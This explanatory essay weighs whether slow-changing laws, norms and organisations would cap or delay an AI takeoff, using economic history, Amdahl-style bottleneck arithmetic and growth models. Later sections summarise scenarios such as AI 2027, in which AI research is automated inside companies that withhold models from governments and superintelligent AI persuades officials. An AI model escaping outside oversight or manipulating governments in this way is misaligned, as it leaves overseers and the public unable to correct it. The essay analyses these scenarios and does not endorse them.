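# Would slow institutional change limit the speed of an AI takeoff?

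## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is a period in which artificial intelligence, or the economy that uses it, starts to advance much faster than before. Writers disagree about how long one would last, with scenarios ranging from minutes to centuries. One argument for a long takeoff, based more on history and economics than on computer science, is that laws, organisations and social customs have often taken decades or generations to change. If an AI-driven transformation needs them to change, it may have to go at their pace.

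The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view an influential recent form in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that the large economic and social effects of AI would take decades to arrive, with a speed limit at every stage between a new AI method and its use across the economy. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

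Many people who work on AI safety hold the opposing view, which the philosopher Dan Williams summarizes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). They expect AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years. They think machines far more capable than any human will follow quickly and will remake the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

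### Institutions, norms and slow variables

Economists more often use the word "institution" for rules than for a body such as a bank or a hospital, which is what it often means in ordinary speech. *Economic Performance through Time*, the 1993 Nobel lecture by the economic historian Douglass North, defined institutions as the "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction". These include formal rules, informal norms, and the way people enforce both. Enforcement belongs in the definition because it changes what a rule does. For a driver, a speed limit with cameras along the road is a different institution from the same limit with nobody watching.

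A formal institution is a written rule that an authority enforces, such as the law requiring drivers to hold a licence. A norm is an unwritten rule that people uphold through what they expect and approve of in one another. Queueing is a norm in many countries, where people who push in face disapproval from others in the queue but no legal penalty.

North distinguished institutions from organisations. Institutions were the rules of the game, and organisations such as firms, parties and universities were the players. In their survey of the field, *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*, Kingston and Caballero (2008) point out that North did not deny that organisations are institutions too, since each has its own rules. For example, a company's procedure for approving new software is a small formal institution, and it can delay a new technology just as a statute can.

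Kingston and Caballero also found that economists had not agreed on what an institution is, which affects estimates of how fast institutions change. Some of the authors they surveyed treated informal rules as nearly fixed, or as taking centuries to change, while others noted that some informal rules change quickly. North held that a government can change formal rules overnight but that norms usually change only gradually. The economist Gérard Roland built a theory on a similar contrast in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions*.

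A slow variable is a quantity that changes much more slowly than the others in a system, so it may determine how fast the others change. One example is the number of trained surgeons in a country. A hospital can buy equipment within a year, but a surgeon needs a decade or more of training, so the number of operations tends to grow only as fast as surgeons are trained. Many economists think of institutions in the same way. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, treats political institutions and the distribution of resources as slow variables and describes a loop that can keep them in place. Political institutions give some groups legal power, and wealth gives some groups power in practice. Together, these decide the economic rules, which largely decide who will be rich and who will rule in the next period.

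### Two kinds of takeoff

People who disagree about the speed of a takeoff are often talking about different events. A 2026 review for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues), distinguishes three. First, someone develops an AI system with a given ability, and the system probably exists only inside the company that built it. Later, firms build the ability into products and daily work. Later still, it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

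A capability takeoff is a rapid rise in what the best AI systems can do, whether or not many people use them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified these takeoffs in 2014 by how long AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. According to Sarma and colleagues, his categories are fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years), and slow (decades to centuries).

An economic takeoff is a rapid rise in economic growth caused by AI. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. A "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense would still be the fastest growth in history, which is a very different prediction from a change that takes three generations.

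The two kinds of takeoff have different causes, and one can happen without the other. AI systems might improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy outside barely changes, or modest improvements might spread everywhere at once.

The usual driver of a capability takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some writers apply the term to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would cover almost every technology ever made, while others reserve it for full automation of the process. They prefer to ask when the loop would accelerate without extra researchers or computing power. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI training methods raises the flow of further improvements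 by more than 1 per cent. If the flow rises by less than that, progress slows unless somebody adds researchers or chips. Their rough estimate, from September 2026, put the loop below that threshold but strengthening.

An economic takeoff depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, including the reorganisation of work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish diffusion from invention (a new AI method) and innovation (a product that uses the method). Reorganisation tends to take the longest. Sarma and colleagues note that after American factories first adopted electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across manufacturing. They add that software spreads more easily than electric motors did, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. But it is much easier for a firm to sign up for a chatbot than to reorganise its work around one.

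### Why history comes into it

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, but the growth of world output has sped up sharply before. Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years and finds three long periods of roughly steady growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. Output doubled about every 224,000 to 230,000 years under hunting and gathering, and about every 860 to 909 years under farming. For industry, Hanson gives two doubling times, 15 years and 6.3 years, because he fitted two models. He preferred the model that gives 6.3 years. It treats the shift to industry as gradual and still unfinished in 1998, so observed growth was closer to the 15-year rate.

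Hanson then asked what a fourth period would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. His preferred model gave a start within the next century and a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. He made this estimate conditional on a faster kind of growth being possible at all, and on the next jump being about as large as the previous ones. The figures for early periods are also rough, because economists derive them from guesses about ancient population by assuming that most people lived near subsistence. In a discussion of the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller of such data called them "so bad" that elaborate mathematics might add little to plain argument.

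Curves of this kind show that growth can speed up enormously, but not what has to be in place first. Many economic historians point to institutions. North argued that trade among strangers is worthwhile only where rules make it safe, and that most societies in history got stuck without such rules. He attributed Western Europe's rise to slowly changing beliefs and competition among many small states, which together produced the institutions behind modern growth. That rise took some eight hundred years, from relative backwardness in the tenth century to dominance by the eighteenth. Other accounts focus on a single political event. Acemoglu recalls a 1989 paper in which North and Barry Weingast argued that the English revolution of 1688–89 helped the economy because a government under Parliament could credibly promise to repay its loans.

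If new institutions came before industrial growth or developed alongside it, then even faster growth might also require new institutions and be delayed until they developed.

### Cap, delay and lag

Institutions can be slow without slowing a takeoff, and when they do slow it they can do so in more than one way.

A *cap* sets a maximum speed. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, because of regulation and because untested drugs are dangerous. Finding a compound faster doesn't shorten its trial. Each later drug that builds on the results of earlier trials also needs its own trial, so trials limit the pace for as long as the rules stay in place.

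A *delay* postpones the start of fast change but doesn't slow the change once it begins. Bans on legal advice from AI, which Kapoor and colleagues also mention, could work this way. Clients would keep paying lawyers while a ban lasted, but once a legislature lifted it, software that already existed could spread within months.

A *lag* means that institutions fall behind and the technology goes ahead regardless. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that more organisations now have policies for the responsible use of AI and more governments have set up safety institutes, but that these measures are not keeping pace with deployment. Fears about a fast takeoff are often fears of a lag. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a century of technological progress within a decade, while human institutions do not speed up to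 match. One of the challenges that would follow, according to their summary for the research institute Forethought, is making norms and laws about the rights of digital beings.

A lag is a reason to worry about a fast takeoff but no reason to expect a slow one. Whether a rule is a cap or a delay depends partly on what people do about it. If a government can lift a cap in five years, the cap will turn out to have been a five-year delay. Kapoor and colleagues complain that many discussions end as soon as somebody names the clinical trial as the bottleneck, when the useful question is whether drug testing could become faster.

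### The argument in three premises

Put as strictly as possible, the case for a slow takeoff runs as follows.

1. A takeoff requires institutional change.
2. Institutional change takes generations.
3. Neither crisis nor AI can greatly shorten it.

Therefore a takeoff takes generations.

The conclusion follows from the three premises if each term keeps the same meaning throughout. "Takeoff" might mean a capability takeoff or an economic one. The institutions that a takeoff requires might be formal rules, while those that take generations to change might be norms. Much of the dispute is about whether the first and second premises refer to the same institutions.

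Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. Narayanan and Kapoor speak of decades rather than generations. The 2026 essay calls for serious reform of existing institutions, and that call makes most sense if people can speed up such reform.

Those who expect a takeoff to happen inside a few AI companies deny premise 1. As Sarma and colleagues describe this position, AI systems automate AI research and compress years of progress into months or weeks, before the wider economy has put the results to use. On this account, a capability takeoff requires no new laws or changes in custom outside the firm. Others deny the premise for economic takeoffs as well, because they expect superintelligent systems to overcome the usual obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies.

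Some scholars of institutions dispute premise 2. Roland holds that political institutions can change almost overnight in a revolution, though he thinks social norms usually change slowly. Historians can point to countries that replaced much of their legal and political order within a few decades. For these critics, only some institutions take generations to change, so whether the argument holds depends on which ones a takeoff would need.

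Two groups reject premise 3. One holds that wars, depressions and other emergencies push through reforms that would otherwise have taken decades. The other expects AI to do part of the work of changing institutions. Sarma and colleagues report the argument that highly capable systems could adapt themselves to each organisation and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment, so the slow spread of earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. AI might also draft the new rules and help to administer them. Defenders of the premise can answer with North's point that norms give a set of rules its legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance that the rules ought to be obeyed. North thought these norms take a long time to develop, and drafting laws faster would not obviously change that.

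## The case that slow institutions limit the speed

In a 2025 guide to their essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They argue that benefits and harms come from deploying AI, and that people must make a long series of decisions before a better model changes the economy. Many of the limits on the speed of change lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design.

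### A speed limit at each stage

A review in Jotwell, a journal about new legal scholarship, illustrates their three stages. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading most law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives each stage its own speed limit.

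| Stage | Speed limit | How people measure progress |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) |
| Innovation | Products are less reliable than tests of the model suggest | Studies of whether professionals work better with the product |
| Early adoption | Users need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

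On invention, Narayanan and Kapoor point to neural networks, which most of the field neglected for decades before they became the basis of modern AI. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but they doubt that new ideas are arriving at the same rate. Kapoor and colleagues added some evidence in November 2026. They tested whether leading AI agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on such research and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on invention, because they think economic effects would be slow even if research sped up without limit.

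Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can handle harder driving, which supplies better data. That process took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of road trials only as far as safety allowed. Offices present a milder version of the problem, because much of the knowledge about an organisation's work exists only in the heads of its staff. An AI product may have to learn it on the job, one firm at a time.

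In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, Steve Newman writes that if each generation of AI has to learn from the use of the previous one, slow adoption will slow invention too. The speed limit would then apply to a capability takeoff as well as an economic one. Newman adds that people who expect fast progress would reply that some skills, such as writing code, can develop in the lab with little outside feedback.

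Safety concerns often hold back early adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. The caution has some basis. Epic, a health software company, made a tool to warn doctors of sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis during testing but was useless in practice.

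Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict, because it often requires many parties to act together. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it are now plain. Professions can also survive predictions that they will disappear. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect radiology to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

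Slow institutions can still change. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. In their clinical-trials example, they ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs by computer simulation and how governments could redesign drug approval. In their view, people can speed up reform, but a more capable model doesn't do that work for them.

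Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. That limit is partly a recommendation, and it lasts only as long as governments want to keep it. Slow institutions also don't protect against every rapid change. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an attacker can cause harm with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it, so AI-assisted crime could rise quickly while the economy changed slowly.

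### Steam engines and electric motors

The historical evidence comes mainly from general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. An IMF (2025) magazine article cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam power came only after 1830, more than 60 years after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. At first the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to raise total productivity much, and employers had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

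Electricity also spread slowly. Edison built generating stations in Manhattan and London in 1881, and motors were driving factory machinery two years later. Yet by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Let's not wait 50 years* (2017).

The layout of the older factories explains much of the delay. A typical steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove the machines through a long shaft and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and arranged the whole factory around the production line. Firms had to work out by trial and error how to organise the work. Workers had more autonomy in the new factories, so firms also needed different ways to hire and train them. The economic historian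 Paul David, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, found that the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central station.

Electrification is good evidence that reorganisation takes a long time, but weaker evidence about laws and norms, since many of the obstacles were buildings, machinery and know-how inside each firm. These obstacles also delayed the productivity gains rather than capping them. Productivity in American manufacturing rose quickly in the 1920s, once enough factories had changed.

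### Cowen and the slow sectors

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the make-up of the economy in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He starts from the "cost disease" that the economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. If factories double their output per worker and schools do not, schools still have to raise pay to stop teachers leaving for factory jobs, so education becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. People keep buying education, and the slow sector takes a growing share of spending. Cowen thinks that a large part of American GDP already consists of inefficient sectors, many of which the government runs or subsidises, and that they won't adopt AI quickly or use it well.

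On this view, the other limits matter more as AI improves. Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). Cowen's list of possible weaknesses included energy, data, regulation and "institutional sluggishness", so only part of this argument is about institutions.

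*Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a forum post, reproduces a related example from Dourado, an economist. As a teenager, Dourado tried to watch a video over a dial-up modem, got about one frame a second, and wrongly concluded that online video would never work. But Dourado would have been right to predict that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth. The post attributes this to legal and social barriers, which are the main obstacles to productivity in some of the largest sectors of the economy and which better technology does little to remove.

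### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law makes the argument more exact. Let *g* be the gated share of a process, meaning the part of its original duration that waits on an institution and that faster AI alone does not shorten. Let *s* be the number of times faster that AI makes everything else. If the process originally took one unit of time, it now takes *g* + (1 − *g*)/*s*, so

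speed-up = 1 / (*g* + (1 − *g*)/*s*).

If a ten-year project spends two of those years waiting for permits, *g* is 0.2. If AI does the other eight years of work 100 times faster, that work takes about a month. The whole project still takes slightly more than two years, so it runs about 4.8 times faster. Making the AI ten times faster again raises that figure only to 4.98. No value of *s* gives more than 5, because the two years of waiting remain.

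At that point reform helps far more than better AI. If the government also issues permits four times faster, the two years become six months. The whole project then takes about seven months, a speed-up of about 17 times.

The result is very sensitive to the gated share, as these figures show.

| Gated share | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
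| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 |

There is no good estimate of the gated share for a whole economy, and it must vary widely between activities. For a new drug it could be high. If discovery took four years and trials and approval took eight, even instant discovery would make the process only 1.5 times faster. For software that needs nobody's permission, the share could be close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a process. They argue that earlier technology has already captured many of the easy gains, and that the slowest remaining steps tend to be protected by regulation or some other outside constraint.

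The calculation holds only if the gated share is fixed and nobody can avoid the gate. A legislature might abolish the permit, or a company might move to a country that doesn't require one. AI might also shorten the wait, for example by preparing the evidence a regulator asks for. Some of the waiting in a drug trial isn't institutional, because doctors need time to see what a drug does in the body. Looser rules would not shorten that part of the wait, though a good enough simulation might replace some of the tests.

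The formula also gives the time one project takes, not the number of projects that can run at once. If AI found ten times as many promising drugs, companies could in principle run ten times as many trials side by side. Each trial would last as long as before, but more new drugs would reach patients every year. Slow trials limit the number of new drugs per year only if something else is scarce, such as volunteers or hospital staff, or if each new drug has to build on the results of the last trial.

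### Growth with one slow input

Economists have applied the bottleneck argument to total output. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones model AI as the continued automation of tasks and ask what happens if some tasks stay hard to automate. Much depends on how easily one input can replace another. A bakery with ten times as much flour but the same ovens can't bake ten times as much bread, because extra flour can't replace ovens. When inputs are poor substitutes for each other, the slowest-growing one sets the long-run growth rate.

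A simple version has two inputs. *A* is whatever AI supplies, and it grows quickly. *B* is whatever institutions hold back, and it grows slowly. Output is

*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative, they are poor substitutes. As *A* becomes very large, the term *A*^ρ shrinks towards zero, and *Y* approaches a fixed multiple of *B*. After that, output can grow only about as fast as *B*. If ρ is positive, AI can increasingly stand in for the slow input, and the fast input sets the pace.

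For example, suppose that ρ is −1 and the two inputs start out equal, with *A* growing by 20 per cent a year and *B* by 1 per cent. Output at first grows by about 10 per cent a year. After 13 years *A* is ten times as large as *B*, and growth has fallen below 3 per cent. After 27 years *A* is a hundred times as large, and growth is about 1.2 per cent. Output roughly doubles in the first 13 years, whereas growth of 1 per cent a year would have raised it by only 14 per cent. A slow input can therefore still allow an extraordinary boom before it brings growth back down.

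As with the simpler formula, the slow input limits growth only while it stays both slow and necessary. Reform might make *B* grow faster, or AI might learn to do without it. If automation eventually reached every task, no slow input would be left and growth could keep accelerating. Aghion and his coauthors also considered a limit unrelated to institutions, that useful ideas might run out. In a line quoted by Marginal Revolution, they compared researchers to fishermen and pointed out that AI "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

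### Bottlenecks in scientific research

Some of the first evidence that bottlenecks move comes from scientific research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 British and American scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spent substantial time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as quantitative and computational work gets faster, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation.

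Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. Doing these tasks faster doesn't get an experiment done. Still, 98 per cent of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

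Saving seven hours a week is a modest gain by the standards of takeoff scenarios. A 40-hour week's work would take 33 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The scientists estimated the saving themselves, and both studies come from companies that sell AI.

The survey supports the arithmetic better than it supports the claim about institutions. An experiment may have to wait for cells to grow or for a machine to become free, and changing the law would not shorten either wait. Some experiments wait for an ethics committee or a regulator, but neither study measures those delays separately. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the Google study, says that discovery is still held back by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at". Such a bottleneck could disappear as AI improves, without any reform.

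### Fast uptake and forecasts that were too slow

People have taken up AI quickly, which seems to count against the argument. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. The study behind the 40 per cent figure also found that people used AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, because most used it rarely. Personal computers were also expensive, whereas anyone could try a chatbot for free. Their guide says the rush to ChatGPT in its first two months mostly reflected curiosity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in that time, but apparently took about another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models,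 which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

Those figures date from 2024 and 2025, and AI has since progressed faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved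 hundreds of other important open problems.

Some forecasts were more accurate than this. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

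Mathematics scores measure capability, which Narayanan and Kapoor expected to rise quickly. Other results that Todd reports are harder to reconcile with their view. By April 2026 AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person three hours, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year. This narrows the gap between capability and reliability, which Narayanan and Kapoor think limits how fast new products appear. AI was also assisting with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4 per cent. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

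Revenue of that size means that many customers find AI worth paying for, so it is better evidence of adoption than a count of users. But it is still less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. So far people have underestimated how fast AI would improve and sell, but not how fast it would change the wider economy.

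The slow view predicts this pattern, but many people who expect a fast takeoff would also expect it at this stage, before AI can do most kinds of work. A sustained jump in productivity across whole industries within a few years would be much stronger evidence against the slow view than any benchmark score. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

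## The case that a fast takeoff would not wait for institutions

Many people who expect a fast takeoff agree that institutions are slow. Some think technology will outpace them, while others expect AI to help people change them within years. Others expect the decisive steps to happen inside a few data centres, where few outside rules apply. Evidence against one of these views may not affect the rest. If nobody could reform drug regulation quickly, that would seriously weaken the case for rapid cures, but not the case that AI will improve itself in a data centre.

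### Technology speeds up and people do not

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on the supply of research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year worldwide. They estimate that, if current trends continued, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched the human total.

One thought experiment illustrates this speed by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts reach the moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The United States bombs Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within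 24 hours would have led to a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

If everything sped up tenfold, including how fast presidents think, history would run faster but end in the same place. But people can't speed up much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting mismatch asymmetric acceleration. In their second thought experiment, technology changes as it did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each new weapon or medicine and would be more likely to make a disastrous mistake.

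Official timetables make the problem worse. In 2020 the FDA, the American drug regulator, held a key meeting about the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. In a world moving ten times faster, a month's wait would be like waiting ten months today.

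The second thought experiment takes the technological change for granted. People who were awake for only 100 minutes a day would build fewer reactors and run fewer drug trials, so technology would slow down too. The conclusion that decisions get worse while technology keeps advancing quickly therefore depends on AI doing most of the technological work. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly allow for this, since they expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

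Legislation already lags behind AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, whereas a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which the threshold doesn't measure. Legislators can't solve this just by acting sooner, because evidence about the risks also arrives slowly and a hasty law may be ineffective or harmful.

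A rapid acceleration could leave institutions behind, and it could also change some of them quickly for the worse. Cunningham and colleagues list "institutional inertia" among its likely effects. They also say that fast technological change might briefly give political elites extra power, which they could use to capture institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start reforming slow institutions now, because they think some reforms will be feasible only before the acceleration begins.

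### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful that people can overcome institutional obstacles in time. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He guesses that biology and medicine would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

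Amodei agrees that extra intelligence adds little when something else is scarce. The limits he mentions include data, the speed of experiments, the laws of physics, and "constraints from humans", such as the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. He says regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.

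So far this is close to Cowen's argument about slow sectors. But Amodei thinks AI would run into these limits at first and then find ways around many of them. For example, it might help improve the clinical trial system, or help set up new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Better laboratory models might also make some human trials unnecessary.

Clinical trials are Amodei's most detailed example. He agrees that bureaucracy slows them down, but he attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need a huge study to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit generally falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against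 Covid in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months might have been enough.

He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for future drugs. In the earlier example of a drug that took 12 years, instant discovery alone made the process only 1.5 times faster. Cutting testing to one year as well would make it 12 times faster.

The Covid vaccines are a favourable case, however. So many people were catching the disease that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within months. Drugs against ageing can't be tested that quickly in the same way, and Amodei says researchers would need a faster method. Regulators also approved the vaccines through an existing system during an emergency, which is better evidence that regulators can hurry than that anyone can rebuild regulation.

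Amodei makes a fairly specific case that medicine could speed up under institutions much like today's. He is less confident about other areas, where he offers only the hope that people will rebuild institutions. He doubts that governments will hand economic policy to AI, or that they should. He calls annual growth of 20 per cent in developing countries a "dream scenario", and describes his ideas for using AI in courts and public services as somewhat vague. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy and peace.

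He also distinguishes between individual and collective decisions, which helps predict where resistance will matter. Individuals usually adopt new health and consumer technologies in the end, even when complaining about them is popular. The technologies that people manage to hold back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. If that pattern continues, a pill that patients can choose for themselves will spread much faster than an automated port that a city has to approve.

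### Starting inside the data centre

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argues that a takeoff doesn't have to begin in the wider economy because AI needs to automate only one job, AI research. AI researchers read papers, think of ideas, run experiments and interpret the results, all on a computer. Their work doesn't require robots or patients, and they rarely have to wait for the outside world.

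Aschenbrenner expects companies to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated AI researchers. Because they would share limited computing power for experiments, he thinks a million times more research effort would make progress only about ten times faster. That would still fit a decade of improvements in AI methods into a year. The resulting systems would then transform robotics, other sciences and finally industry.

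*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a similar story in much more detail. As Inference Magazine's review summarizes it, AI does all AI research by September 2027, and progress is 50 times faster than when the authors were writing. The leading companies stop releasing their best models, so most governments don't learn what is happening until a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and by then other countries can't stop the race.

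Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, slow the improvement of AI, while others, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory, slow its use. If both kinds are strong, AI has to spread through the economy bit by bit to improve, and a takeoff lasts decades. *AI 2027* treats the limits on improvement as fairly weak, so in the scenario AI becomes superintelligent in about a year, before it has had to deal with most regulators or factories. Alexander adds that there would be no time to pass safety laws, so safety would depend on a few people inside the company.

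This kind of takeoff doesn't need a booming economy to pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a company's models improve, it can buy more chips with its own revenue, even if the economy's total output hardly changes. They also think AI might improve quickly only in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. The company would then have a capability takeoff, but an economic takeoff might not follow.

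Institutions matter again once AI starts to build things in the physical world. Alexander compares this stage with Willow Run, a factory Ford built for the American government during the Second World War. It was producing a bomber every hour within three years of the government's request. The scenario estimates that superintelligent AI could transform industry in about one year, though Alexander himself is sceptical. He also suggests special economic zones, where AI systems could build factories without the usual regulations.

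But a special economic zone exists only if a government creates it, and by Alexander's own account Willow Run had almost unlimited government support. In both cases a government has to change or suspend its own rules quickly. That is far easier than changing the laws and customs of a whole society, so Alexander's version needs some reform, but much less than the slow view assumes. He expects governments to agree, partly because they would fear falling behind their rivals and partly because superintelligent AI would be very persuasive.

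### Pressure from competitors

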